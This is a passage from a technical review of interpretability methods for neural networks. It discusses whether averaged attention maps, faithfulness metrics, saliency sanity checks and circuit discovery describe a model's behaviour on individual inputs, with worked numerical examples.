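| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 2.36 | 0.47 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens without a repeat | 0.29 | −0.82 | 0.41 | 2.00 |

The added loss is the increase in loss from replacing every head. On the repeated tokens, this replacement made GPT-2 about 10,000 times less likely to continue the pattern correctly. Unusual routing accounted for 0.37 of GPT-2's deviation of 0.46 there, which makes sense because the task requires a head to find one specific earlier token. Contextualised values mattered more in Gemma-2, where they accounted for 0.21 of the deviation of 0.50 on the prompts with examples.

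But a large deviation on a prompt does not show that the model learned anything from it. In GPT-2, the deviation is as large on random tokens, where there is nothing to learn, as on web text, probably because averages from real text fit random strings badly. Similarly, in Gemma-2, the replacement increases the loss almost as much on random tokens as on web text. Some of the increase on web text may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from removing useful information about the context.

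Adler and colleagues also point out that the deviation separates the four kinds of prompt but does not rank the prompts within each kind. This is a correlation between groups, with the limits that Robinson described for states and census divisions. In a second experiment, which comes closer to single cases, they ran GPT-2 on 500 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long and repeated once. In the second copy, the loss dropped and the deviation rose. When they binned the tokens by how much the deviation had risen, each successive bin showed a larger drop in loss.

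### Errors that cancel

Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 to find those that depend most on context. For each head and each token, they averaged the output over all contexts, then compared this average with the averaged prediction. The top 20 included three heads known to continue repeated patterns and several that carry information about position.

Four heads that always attend to the previous token ranked near the bottom, even though predictions from their averages are badly wrong in every context. Suppose "was" directly follows "it" in a fifth of the contexts that contain both. The average weight from "was" to "it" is then 0.2, but a previous-token head gives "it" a weight of either 1 or 0. The errors have opposite signs and cancel in the average. A low rank therefore means only that a head has no systematic error for each token across the population of contexts.

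Vig and Belinkov reached the opposite conclusion about a head of this kind in the same model. They averaged by position instead of by token, and the mean map fitted each sentence almost perfectly. The previous-token rule is simple and constant, but it appears only in the average by position. A head that varies a lot around one average may therefore still follow a fixed rule, and a researcher should try more than one way of aligning the cases before concluding that the head's behaviour depends on the case.

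Averages over the prompts for one task can also carry the type of answer without the specific answer. Adler and colleagues averaged head outputs over prompts that listed countries with their capitals, subtracted the corpus prediction, and added the resulting vector to new prompts that contained no examples. GPT-2 then named a capital city on all 120 tests, but almost never the right one. Gemma-2 gave the correct capital 91% of the time when the researchers chose the heads by activation patching, but only 1% of the time when they chose the heads with the largest deviation.

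### Heads that copy, token by token

A language model often has to copy something from its prompt, such as a name or a number. The attention heads that do this are called retrieval heads. Researchers have looked for them by scoring every head on many prompts, averaging each head's scores and keeping the top-ranked heads as a fixed list. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the heads on such a list are the ones active at each step.

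The researchers hid the sentence "The magic word is ..." in a long document and asked the model for the word, which was a long random string so that the model could not have memorised it. At each step, a head scores 1 if the token that gets most of its attention is in the hidden sentence and is identical to the token the model generates. Otherwise the head scores 0.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads scored 1 at some step, but only about 13 did so at a time. The standard deviation was 7.7, so the number also changed a lot from step to step. The researchers compared the active heads *D* with a fixed list *F* of the 20 heads with the best averages, using the Jaccard index:

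$$J=\frac{|D\cap F|}{|D\cup F|}$$

The index is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no heads. Its average was 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across the five models. The index between the active heads at one step and those at the next was only 0.28.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list misses much of what happens at each step. But part of the low overlap comes from the difference in size between the sets. Llama-2-13B has about 6 active heads at a time, so even if all of them were on the list, the index would be only about 0.31 (roughly 6/20). The observed 0.21 is about two thirds of that maximum.

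The published figures also give a minimum for the share of active heads that are on the list. The denominator of the index is never smaller than the list, so the average number of shared heads is at least the average index times the length of the list. For Llama-3.1-8B this is 0.35 × 20, or 7 of the 13 active heads. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a list of 100 heads, so the same calculation works there, provided that all the averages cover the same steps:

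| Model | Active heads per step | Index with the top 20 | Highest possible index | Minimum share in the top 20 | Minimum share in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 54% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 65% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 46% | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 67% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 60% | 99% |

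The last column contradicts the paper's conclusion that even a broad fixed list leaves out most of the active heads. Lin and colleagues took the fall in the index for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.35 to 0.12 with the longer list, as confirmation of this. But with 13 active heads and a list of 100, the index cannot exceed 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that nearly all the active heads are on the list. At least 138 of the 238 heads that ever copied are not on it, but together they supply at most 5% of the activity.

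The average identifies the pool of heads that do the copying, about a tenth of all heads in Llama-3.1-8B, but not which of them are active on a given token. At a typical step, only 13 heads are active anywhere in the model, so most of the pool is inactive, including at least 7 of the heads on the list of 20.

The all-or-nothing score also exaggerates the changes between steps. If a head gives 0.51 of its attention to the right token and 0.49 to another, a shift of 0.02 lowers its score from 1 to 0, even though its output barely changes.

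The changes follow a pattern, though. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict which heads were active at each step from the model's final vector at that step. Its F1 score, which combines missed heads and false alarms, was between 0.80 and 0.86 out of 1. They also found a correlation of 0.93 between that vector and the heads active one step later, which they describe as a planning mechanism. But a model that copies a string in order will show such a correlation even without planning, because its place in the string largely determines what it copies next.

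### Masking the active heads

To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model twice at every step. In the first run, they noted which heads were active and discarded the generated token. In the second, they masked those heads and regenerated the token. For comparison, they masked the same number of heads on average, taken either from the top of the fixed list or at random.

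Llama-3.1-8B failed to reproduce the string at almost every document length and position when the active heads were masked. Masking the heads on the fixed list, or random heads, caused failures at only some lengths and positions. When the researchers masked the active heads a few at a time, other heads started to copy, including 4.5 to 7 from the fixed list at the peak, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20 heads.

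This is good evidence that the active heads contribute to the copying, which their attention alone would not show. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that they are irreplaceable. The researchers chose these heads because they attended to the token that the model was about to produce, then counted it as damage when the model no longer produced that token. This selection favored the active heads over those from the fixed list. Some heads on the fixed list were also idle at that step, so masking them left part of the active set running.

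The measure of success also magnifies small effects, because a single wrong character counts as complete failure. If the string takes 20 tokens and masking leaves each of them 80% likely to be right, the whole string will be right only about 1% of the time. A fairer test would be to record the active heads while the model copies one random string, and mask them while it copies another.

The second task avoids part of this problem. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require the model to combine several facts from different passages, so it rarely just copies the next word. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each head by the share of its attention that goes to the passages with the needed facts:

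$$S=\frac{\text{attention to the needed facts}}{\text{attention to all tokens except sinks and the most recent ones}}$$

This score does not depend on the generated token. Different heads again had high scores at different stages of the answer, and masking the highest-scoring heads at each step did far more damage than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. But the score leaves out attention sinks, so a head with 99% of its attention on the first token and 1% on the needed facts gets the highest possible score.

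In a last experiment, when the model seemed unsure, the researchers let it read only the text around the positions that five chosen heads attended to most. The small prediction network chose these heads afresh each time, or the researchers took them from a fixed list. The score, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap with the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.559 with freshly chosen heads and 0.510 with fixed ones. Llama-3.2-3B did worse with fresh heads, scoring 0.499 compared with 0.539 for fixed ones. The other three models did slightly better with fresh heads, by less than 0.02. With ten heads instead of five, the advantage in Llama-3.1-8B shrank to 0.011, and ten random heads did about as well as the ten fixed ones. For this purpose, a list based on averages is often nearly as good as a choice made for each case, even though it is wrong about many individual steps.

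### Criteria for one prompt and for a style of prompt

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, use the term "retrieval head" in a different sense. They convert a head's output into a ranking of vocabulary words. For a single prompt, a head counts as a retrieval head if the correct answer is among its top ten words, wherever the model got the answer from. For a style of prompt, such as instructions or lists of examples, a head counts if it does so on at least 10% of the prompts.

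This separates the instance claim from the population claim, but the 10% threshold makes the population claim weak. A head that retrieves the answer on 12 of 100 prompts is on the list for that style, even though it does not retrieve the answer on the other 88.

Yang and colleagues use the same two levels for a second group, called lexical task heads, whose top words describe the task instead of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of these heads produces words such as "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital and "companies" when it asks who makes a product. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were on the lists for both instructions and examples. Because the threshold is low, a particular instruction and a particular list of examples don't necessarily share 73% of their heads.

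The heads responded more strongly to some prompts than to others. Prompts that the model answered correctly tended to activate more of the shared heads, and to produce larger outputs from them, than prompts it got wrong. Accuracy also rose with the number or strength of these heads in 14 of 17 tasks, although each data point is an average over all the prompts with a given number of examples. The direct evidence comes from an intervention. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs on failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful prompts, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly.

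Some failures came from a single ambiguous example. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, which is both the missile's maker and its country. The researchers then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, expecting its maker, Dodge, but the model output "America". Compared with prompts with clear examples, prompts with this ambiguous pair tended to activate the heads for naming a maker less and the heads for naming a country more. The list of heads for "name the maker" was the same for both kinds of prompt, so the researchers could not have used it to predict which prompts would fail.

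## Interventions on single predictions

To test an attention map of one referral letter, a researcher can delete the line the map highlights, or move the attention elsewhere, and see whether the urgency score changes. Lin's team ran this kind of test when they masked the retrieval heads active at a given step. But the result depends partly on what the researcher substitutes for what she removes, and on whether the altered model still works normally.

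### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In 2019, three groups disagreed about what such tests show. They studied text classifiers built on recurrent networks, which read words in order and give each word a vector that also reflects its neighbours. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text therefore has one attention map, which researchers often presented as the reason for the prediction.

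Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that a faithful map should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing its weights should change the prediction. They first ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The mean τ was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews. On one class of newsgroup posts it was 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the two rankings were slightly negatively correlated in many posts. The mean for film reviews rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that handles each word separately.

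The second experiment kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times per text. The model gave one negative review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the review's attention map highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling changed the prediction by a median of 0.006.

In the third experiment, they searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original weights for each text while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and about 0.69 for maps with no overlap. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. Many other texts had alternative weights with a divergence close to the maximum. The main exception was hospital summaries that the model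 classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

For these texts, the searches prove that the prediction did not require the recorded weights, but not that the model ignored "waste". In a recurrent network, the vector for "was" can carry information about "waste", so moving the weight may leave much of the evidence in place. The median change of 0.006 from shuffling is also less dramatic than it looks. A rise of that size, from 0.010 to 0.016, increases the odds by about 60%, and up to half of the shuffles could have produced much larger changes.

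### Removing weights in order

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of what information those vectors carry from other words. In their main models, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences. They set one sentence's weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

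In 8% to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the class but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in under 3%. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed the class. The sentence with the largest weight therefore tends to be more influential than a random one, but a document often contains several sentences that are each enough for the classification.

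Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the model's predicted class changed. They compared removing items in order of attention weight with removing them in order of gradient, which measures how fast the model's confidence in its choice changes with each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

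This is evidence about individual documents. If removing three sentences changes the class, but removing sentences in order of attention weight takes six, the weights did not rank the most decisive sentences first in that document. The ratio of 1.6 describes only how often this happens. If the ratio were exactly 1.6 to 1 with no ties, attention would still be the better guide in 38% of documents, and the map alone doesn't show which ones.

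### Weights trained as a whole

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the adversarial weights. An attention layer computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new ones text by text, so they did not show that any working model would produce them. An IMDb review of average length also has 179 weights that combine into one number, which leaves a lot of freedom to find different weights that give nearly the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

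They therefore trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while attending differently. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two models' predictions, the second is the difference between their attention maps, and λ sets the balance between them. On IMDb, one such adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, although the mean distance between their maps was 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that results like this support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but showed that searching text by text exaggerates how easy it is.

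They also used the weights to guide a simpler classifier that sees each word in isolation. The table gives F1 scores for two hospital datasets and two sets of film reviews:

| Classifier and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
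| Word by word, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were good guides, and the adversary's were much worse on every dataset except anaemia. Using equal weights lowered the recurrent model's performance only slightly on SST, and even less on two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets because altering the weights of a model that hardly needs attention is a weak test.

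The guide test shows that learned attention tends to fall on informative words, but not that the adversary's maps are unfaithful to the adversary. The adversary may have moved the evidence into the vectors of other words and read it from there. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) makes the related criticism that, without knowing which explanations are plausible for a dataset, nobody can tell whether a very different map is a false explanation or a second valid one.

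The two results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that many individual predictions stay about the same when the attention weights change, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights carry useful information over a whole dataset. Their scores don't settle what happened in any individual review. A mean distance of 0.615 could come from maps that all differ by about that much, or from 89% of reviews with completely different maps and 11% with identical ones. To find out whether the word "waste" determined the model's prediction for one review, a researcher has to change that word in that review.

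### Shifting attention in generative models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (July 2026) studied this question in four models that generate text: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two versions of LLaMA-3.2, with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. Attention to a token, averaged over all heads, falls steeply with its distance. Dangal and Shakya suspected that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) relay information across this distance. If so, more attention to them should help.

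To test this, they added a bonus to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all layers and heads:

$$\alpha'_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+B_j\right)$$

*B* is the bonus for function tokens and 0 for the others. With a bonus of 2, mean attention to function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, but on average less than 0.3% of all attention moved to a given token. The change can still be large in some heads. If only one token receives the bonus, its weight can rise from 0.10 to 0.45, but only from 0.90 to 0.99.

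GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement. The larger LLaMA got worse, by up to 5 percentage points. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens. Dangal and Shakya call this a net effect of about zero and conclude that mean attention largely describes a model's processing and does not control it.

The experiment supports this only weakly. It included a check that attention had moved at a distance of five tokens, but no such check at the longer distances where it found no benefit. The LLaMA results rest on two random seeds. Adding the same bonus everywhere may also help in some heads and do harm in others. The effects are reported as changes in "degradation", and the only formula given for it is the fall in attention with distance, so it is unclear how far the results measure what the models predict.

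A second experiment did measure predictions. Each prompt contained four facts about invented names, and a model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials, the smaller LLaMA in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. By that distance attention had fallen by 82% in OPT, 90% in LLaMA and 92% in GPT-2, so the models that kept more attention retrieved better, though three models of different sizes can't show that attention was the cause. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless present the gap between OPT and LLaMA as the best evidence that the fall in attention does not predict retrieval. The better evidence for their view is that OPT and LLaMA retrieved more names at longer distances, where attention was lower, although the longer prompts also spaced the facts further apart.

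Even a clean null result here would not show whether one head's attention to one comma mattered on a particular prompt, because it would be about function tokens in general.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Other tests leave the attention weights alone and change the input. A deletion curve for one image takes four steps:

1. Rank the patches of the image by their importance on the map.
2. Remove the most important few per cent and record the model's confidence in its original prediction.
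3. Repeat until no patches remain.
4. Compute the area under the curve of confidence against the share removed.

In the deletion test, a small area under the confidence curve is good because it means confidence fell early. If confidence is 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after removing 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the patches, the area is 0.275. If it is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the area is 0.6. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so a large area is good. *RISE* (2018) describes both procedures for pixels.

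For text, researchers often use a single cut. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the two usual scores for a set of highlighted words *R*, where *s* is the model's score for its prediction:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(R)$$

An explanation has high comprehensiveness if removing the highlighted words substantially weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency if those words alone nearly reproduce it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

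For example, a referral letter mentions chest pain twice and gives the patient's age, and its urgency score is 0.9. Removing one mention of chest pain leaves the score at 0.9, while removing the age lowers it to 0.7. With only one mention the score is 0.7, and with only the age it is 0.5. A map that highlights one mention therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.2, and a map that highlights the age has a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.4. The first map is better by sufficiency and the second by comprehensiveness. Both rankings are correct, because sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the highlighted words are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when they are removed.

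Deletion also requires something to put in place of the deleted part. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four replacements on a model that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. These are the deletion areas for two kinds of map and for patches removed at random:

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Grad-SAM |
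|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.352 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.373 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.377 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.412 |

With black patches, both maps look hardly better than chance. The black and white values lay outside the range of the test scans, so the model may have reacted to the strange patches as well as to the missing tissue. Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, which avoids this problem by preventing the transformer from reading a patch. But an incomplete scan can still be unlike anything in the training data.

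The choice of replacement can change which map scores best. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested four pairs of model and map on images of silicon wafers. Attention rollout on a vision transformer had the best deletion score when they replaced pixels with zeros, but only the third best when they blurred the pixels instead. Blurring a small defect may leave enough of it visible for the model to recognise.

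Comparing a map for one class with a map for all classes can also mislead. Grad-CAM explains one class, such as "malignant", while rollout produces the same map for every class. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps for the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area (lower is better) rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which removed about four fifths of its advantage over random deletion. Rollout scored 0.413, so Grad-CAM went from much better than rollout to worse.

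### Randomising the model's weights

A map can look convincing because it traces the outlines in an image, regardless of what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a check for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for an image, then replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, starting at the top layer and continuing down one layer or block at a time until all were random. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

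The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network was randomised, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map from a randomised network as from a trained one. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar, but the signs no longer matched those in the original map.

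Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. A method that gives the same maps for these networks as for normally trained ones cannot explain what a network learned about the relation between images and labels.

If a method fails these checks, that is strong evidence against using it to explain a model, whether for one image or for many. Passing is only weak evidence for the method, because one that produced random noise from the model's parameters would also pass.

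### Noise and retraining

Stability tests ask whether a map survives changes that should not matter. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, an October 2026 paper, applied them to models that predict how many more cycles a jet engine will run. Each map scores sensor readings over the last 30 cycles. The researchers added slight noise to the readings of 40 engines and compared the rankings before and after. For deletion, they set the top 20% of readings to zero and measured the average change in the prediction:

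| Map | Rank correlation under noise | Rank correlation between two trained models | Change after deletion, in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.98 | 0.63 | 35.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.98 | 0.56 | 35.3 |
| Attention | 0.98 | not measured | 12.6 |

All three maps were almost perfectly stable under noise, but deleting the readings that attention ranked highest had only about a third of the effect of deleting those ranked highest by the other two maps. A map can be stable and wrong, for instance if it highlights the same irrelevant readings every time. But the comparison is not quite fair to attention, because its map came from a transformer and the other two came from a recurrent network. The attention map also gave all sensors at a given moment the same score, so it could not single out a sensor.

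The lower agreement between two networks trained from different random starts may arise because the maps are unreliable or because the networks use different sensors, in which case faithful maps should differ. Running the deletion test on each network with its own map and with the other network's map would help to distinguish these causes. If each network's output changes more when sensors are deleted according to its own map, at least part of the disagreement comes from the networks using different sensors.

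### Good average scores and bad individual maps

Researchers usually run these tests one input at a time and then publish the mean. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), each comprehensiveness check gives 1 if removing the highlighted words changes the prediction and 0 otherwise. The final score averages these results over different numbers of highlighted words, and then over all texts in the dataset.

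Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, pointed out that such a score measures the fidelity of a method, while people who act on a single prediction need to know how faithful the explanation of that prediction is. They ranked the saliency methods separately for each image and tested how well the rankings agreed. On the image classifier they studied, the metrics could be unreliable for individual maps, so the method with the best average score may not be the best for a given image.

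Suppose the hospital tests two methods on 100 letters. For each letter, it deletes the line that the map ranks highest and records how far the urgency score falls, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Fall in the urgency score | Letters with method A | Letters with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **0.63** | **0.60** |

Method A has the better mean, but for 30 letters it highlights a line whose removal has no effect. A confidence interval doesn't show this. The 95% interval for method A's mean runs from about 0.55 to 0.71, and no single letter's value falls inside it. With 10,000 letters in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 0.62 to 0.64, and the map would still fail the test on 3,000 letters.

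The mean score has to be very high before it rules out a large share of bad maps. If scores lie between 0 and 1, up to 41% of maps could score 0.1 or less when the mean is 0.63, but no more than 6% could when the mean is 0.95.

The deletion area varied widely across the wafer images. For attention rollout, Jia and colleagues report a mean of 0.211 over 594 maps, with a 95% interval of 0.192 to 0.231. The standard deviation was 0.233, larger than the mean. The average was 0.073 for wafers with a defect in the centre, 0.348 for scratches and 0.593 for wafers with no defect.

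A map can have a large area under its deletion curve without being bad. On a wafer without a defect, there may be no small region whose removal should change the prediction. The curve also starts at the model's initial confidence, so more confident predictions tend to have larger areas even when the ranking is equally good. Before calling a single map unfaithful, a researcher should compare its curve with curves for random deletions on the same image.

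Some papers report more than a mean. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also reports the standard deviation over 500 examples. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports how often its faithfulness check fails, from 6% to 26% depending on dataset and method. A failure rate is more useful to someone checking a single case, because it estimates the chance that an explanation like theirs is wrong.

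### Backup components

A test can also make a faithful map look wrong when other parts of the model compensate for the part removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer causes another to increase its effect and partly make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual heads, in models of several sizes and families. The compensation was imperfect, so removing a head still caused a small but noticeable change in the output.

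Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score of the correct next word. When a researcher removes it, a later head's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.9, so the word's score falls by only 0.6. The removal alone would suggest that the first head contributed less than a third of what it did. The researcher can find the other 1.4 by comparing the head's direct contribution in the intact run with the fall in the final score, or by removing the head while holding the later one at its original value.

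The average effect of an intervention can also mislead. If a backup component fully replaces a head on 95% of prompts and fails on the rest, the average effect of removing the head is close to zero, even though the head contributed on every prompt and was necessary on 5% of them.

The input can contain backups too. In the referral letter that mentions chest pain twice, deleting either mention leaves the urgency score at 0.9, but deleting both lowers it to 0.5.

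## One circuit for a task, or a different circuit for each prompt

Because one component can stand in for another, removing components one at a time doesn't fully show how a model does a task. Many researchers instead look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that can do the task by itself. They usually find it by averaging over hundreds of prompts, so a circuit can misdescribe what the model does on a single prompt for the same reasons an averaged attention map can.

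### How researchers find a circuit by averaging

Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects each component to every later component that reads its output. The most common test task is indirect-object identification, where the model should complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to" with "Anna". Researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer.

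For each prompt *x*, they score every edge *e* by how much the output changes when that edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG, a popular method, estimates this change from gradients so that the researcher doesn't have to run the model once per edge. The next step is to average the scores over all *n* prompts:

$$\bar s(e)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(e;x_i)$$

The circuit consists of the edges with the largest averages. Researchers often choose the smallest such set that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour on new prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that no step in this procedure checks whether the model handles all the prompts the same way.

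Suppose a model uses different edges for two kinds of prompt:

| Edge | Score, first kind | Score, second kind | Mean, half of each kind | Mean, 90% first kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |

If the two kinds of prompts are equally common and the researcher keeps two edges, the circuit consists of edges 1 and 2, although no prompt uses both. If 90% of the prompts are of the first kind, edge 2 drops out, even though it matters most for the second kind. Edge 4 affects every prompt, but its mean is zero in the even mixture because its positive and negative scores cancel.

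To test a circuit *C*, researchers run the model with only the circuit's edges intact, while all the others carry values from the corrupted prompt. They then compute the faithfulness ratio:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is how much the model's output favors the right answer over the wrong one, *G* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge corrupted. If *m* is 4 for *G*, −1 for ∅ and 3 for the circuit, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. The ratio exceeds 1 if *m* is higher for the circuit than for *G*, and it is negative if *m* is lower for the circuit than for ∅.

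### One circuit from two tasks

A circuit can have a high faithfulness ratio even if no prompt uses all of it. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks in equal parts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was addition. In the other, entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and asks for the contents of one box. They found a circuit for each task and another for the mixture, keeping the top 5% of edges each time:

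| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the model appears to do the two tasks in different ways. Yet the mixture produced one circuit that is faithful to both. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The circuit therefore mostly combines parts of two mechanisms, which the faithfulness ratios alone don't show.

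The same percentages show that many edges in a circuit may be unnecessary. All three circuits are about the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only about 43% of the addition circuit's edges. It still scores 0.92 on addition, the same as the complete addition circuit.

### Variants of a single task

Researchers wouldn't deliberately study addition and boxes as one task, so it matters more whether prompts for a single task also need different circuits. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter. In the indirect-object task, for example, they used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on those prompts than the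 other variant's own circuit, by more than the estimated sampling noise.

Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The totals mostly come from entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs. Some of its failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Sequence continuation needed only one circuit for all its variants.

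The 7 pairs that transfer in neither direction are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues note that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar limits for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. The circuits worked on new prompts that kept the original pairs' structure, but often failed when both the sentence beginnings and the expected completions changed. The full models could still do the task, so the circuits left out something the models use.

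### Tracing each prompt separately

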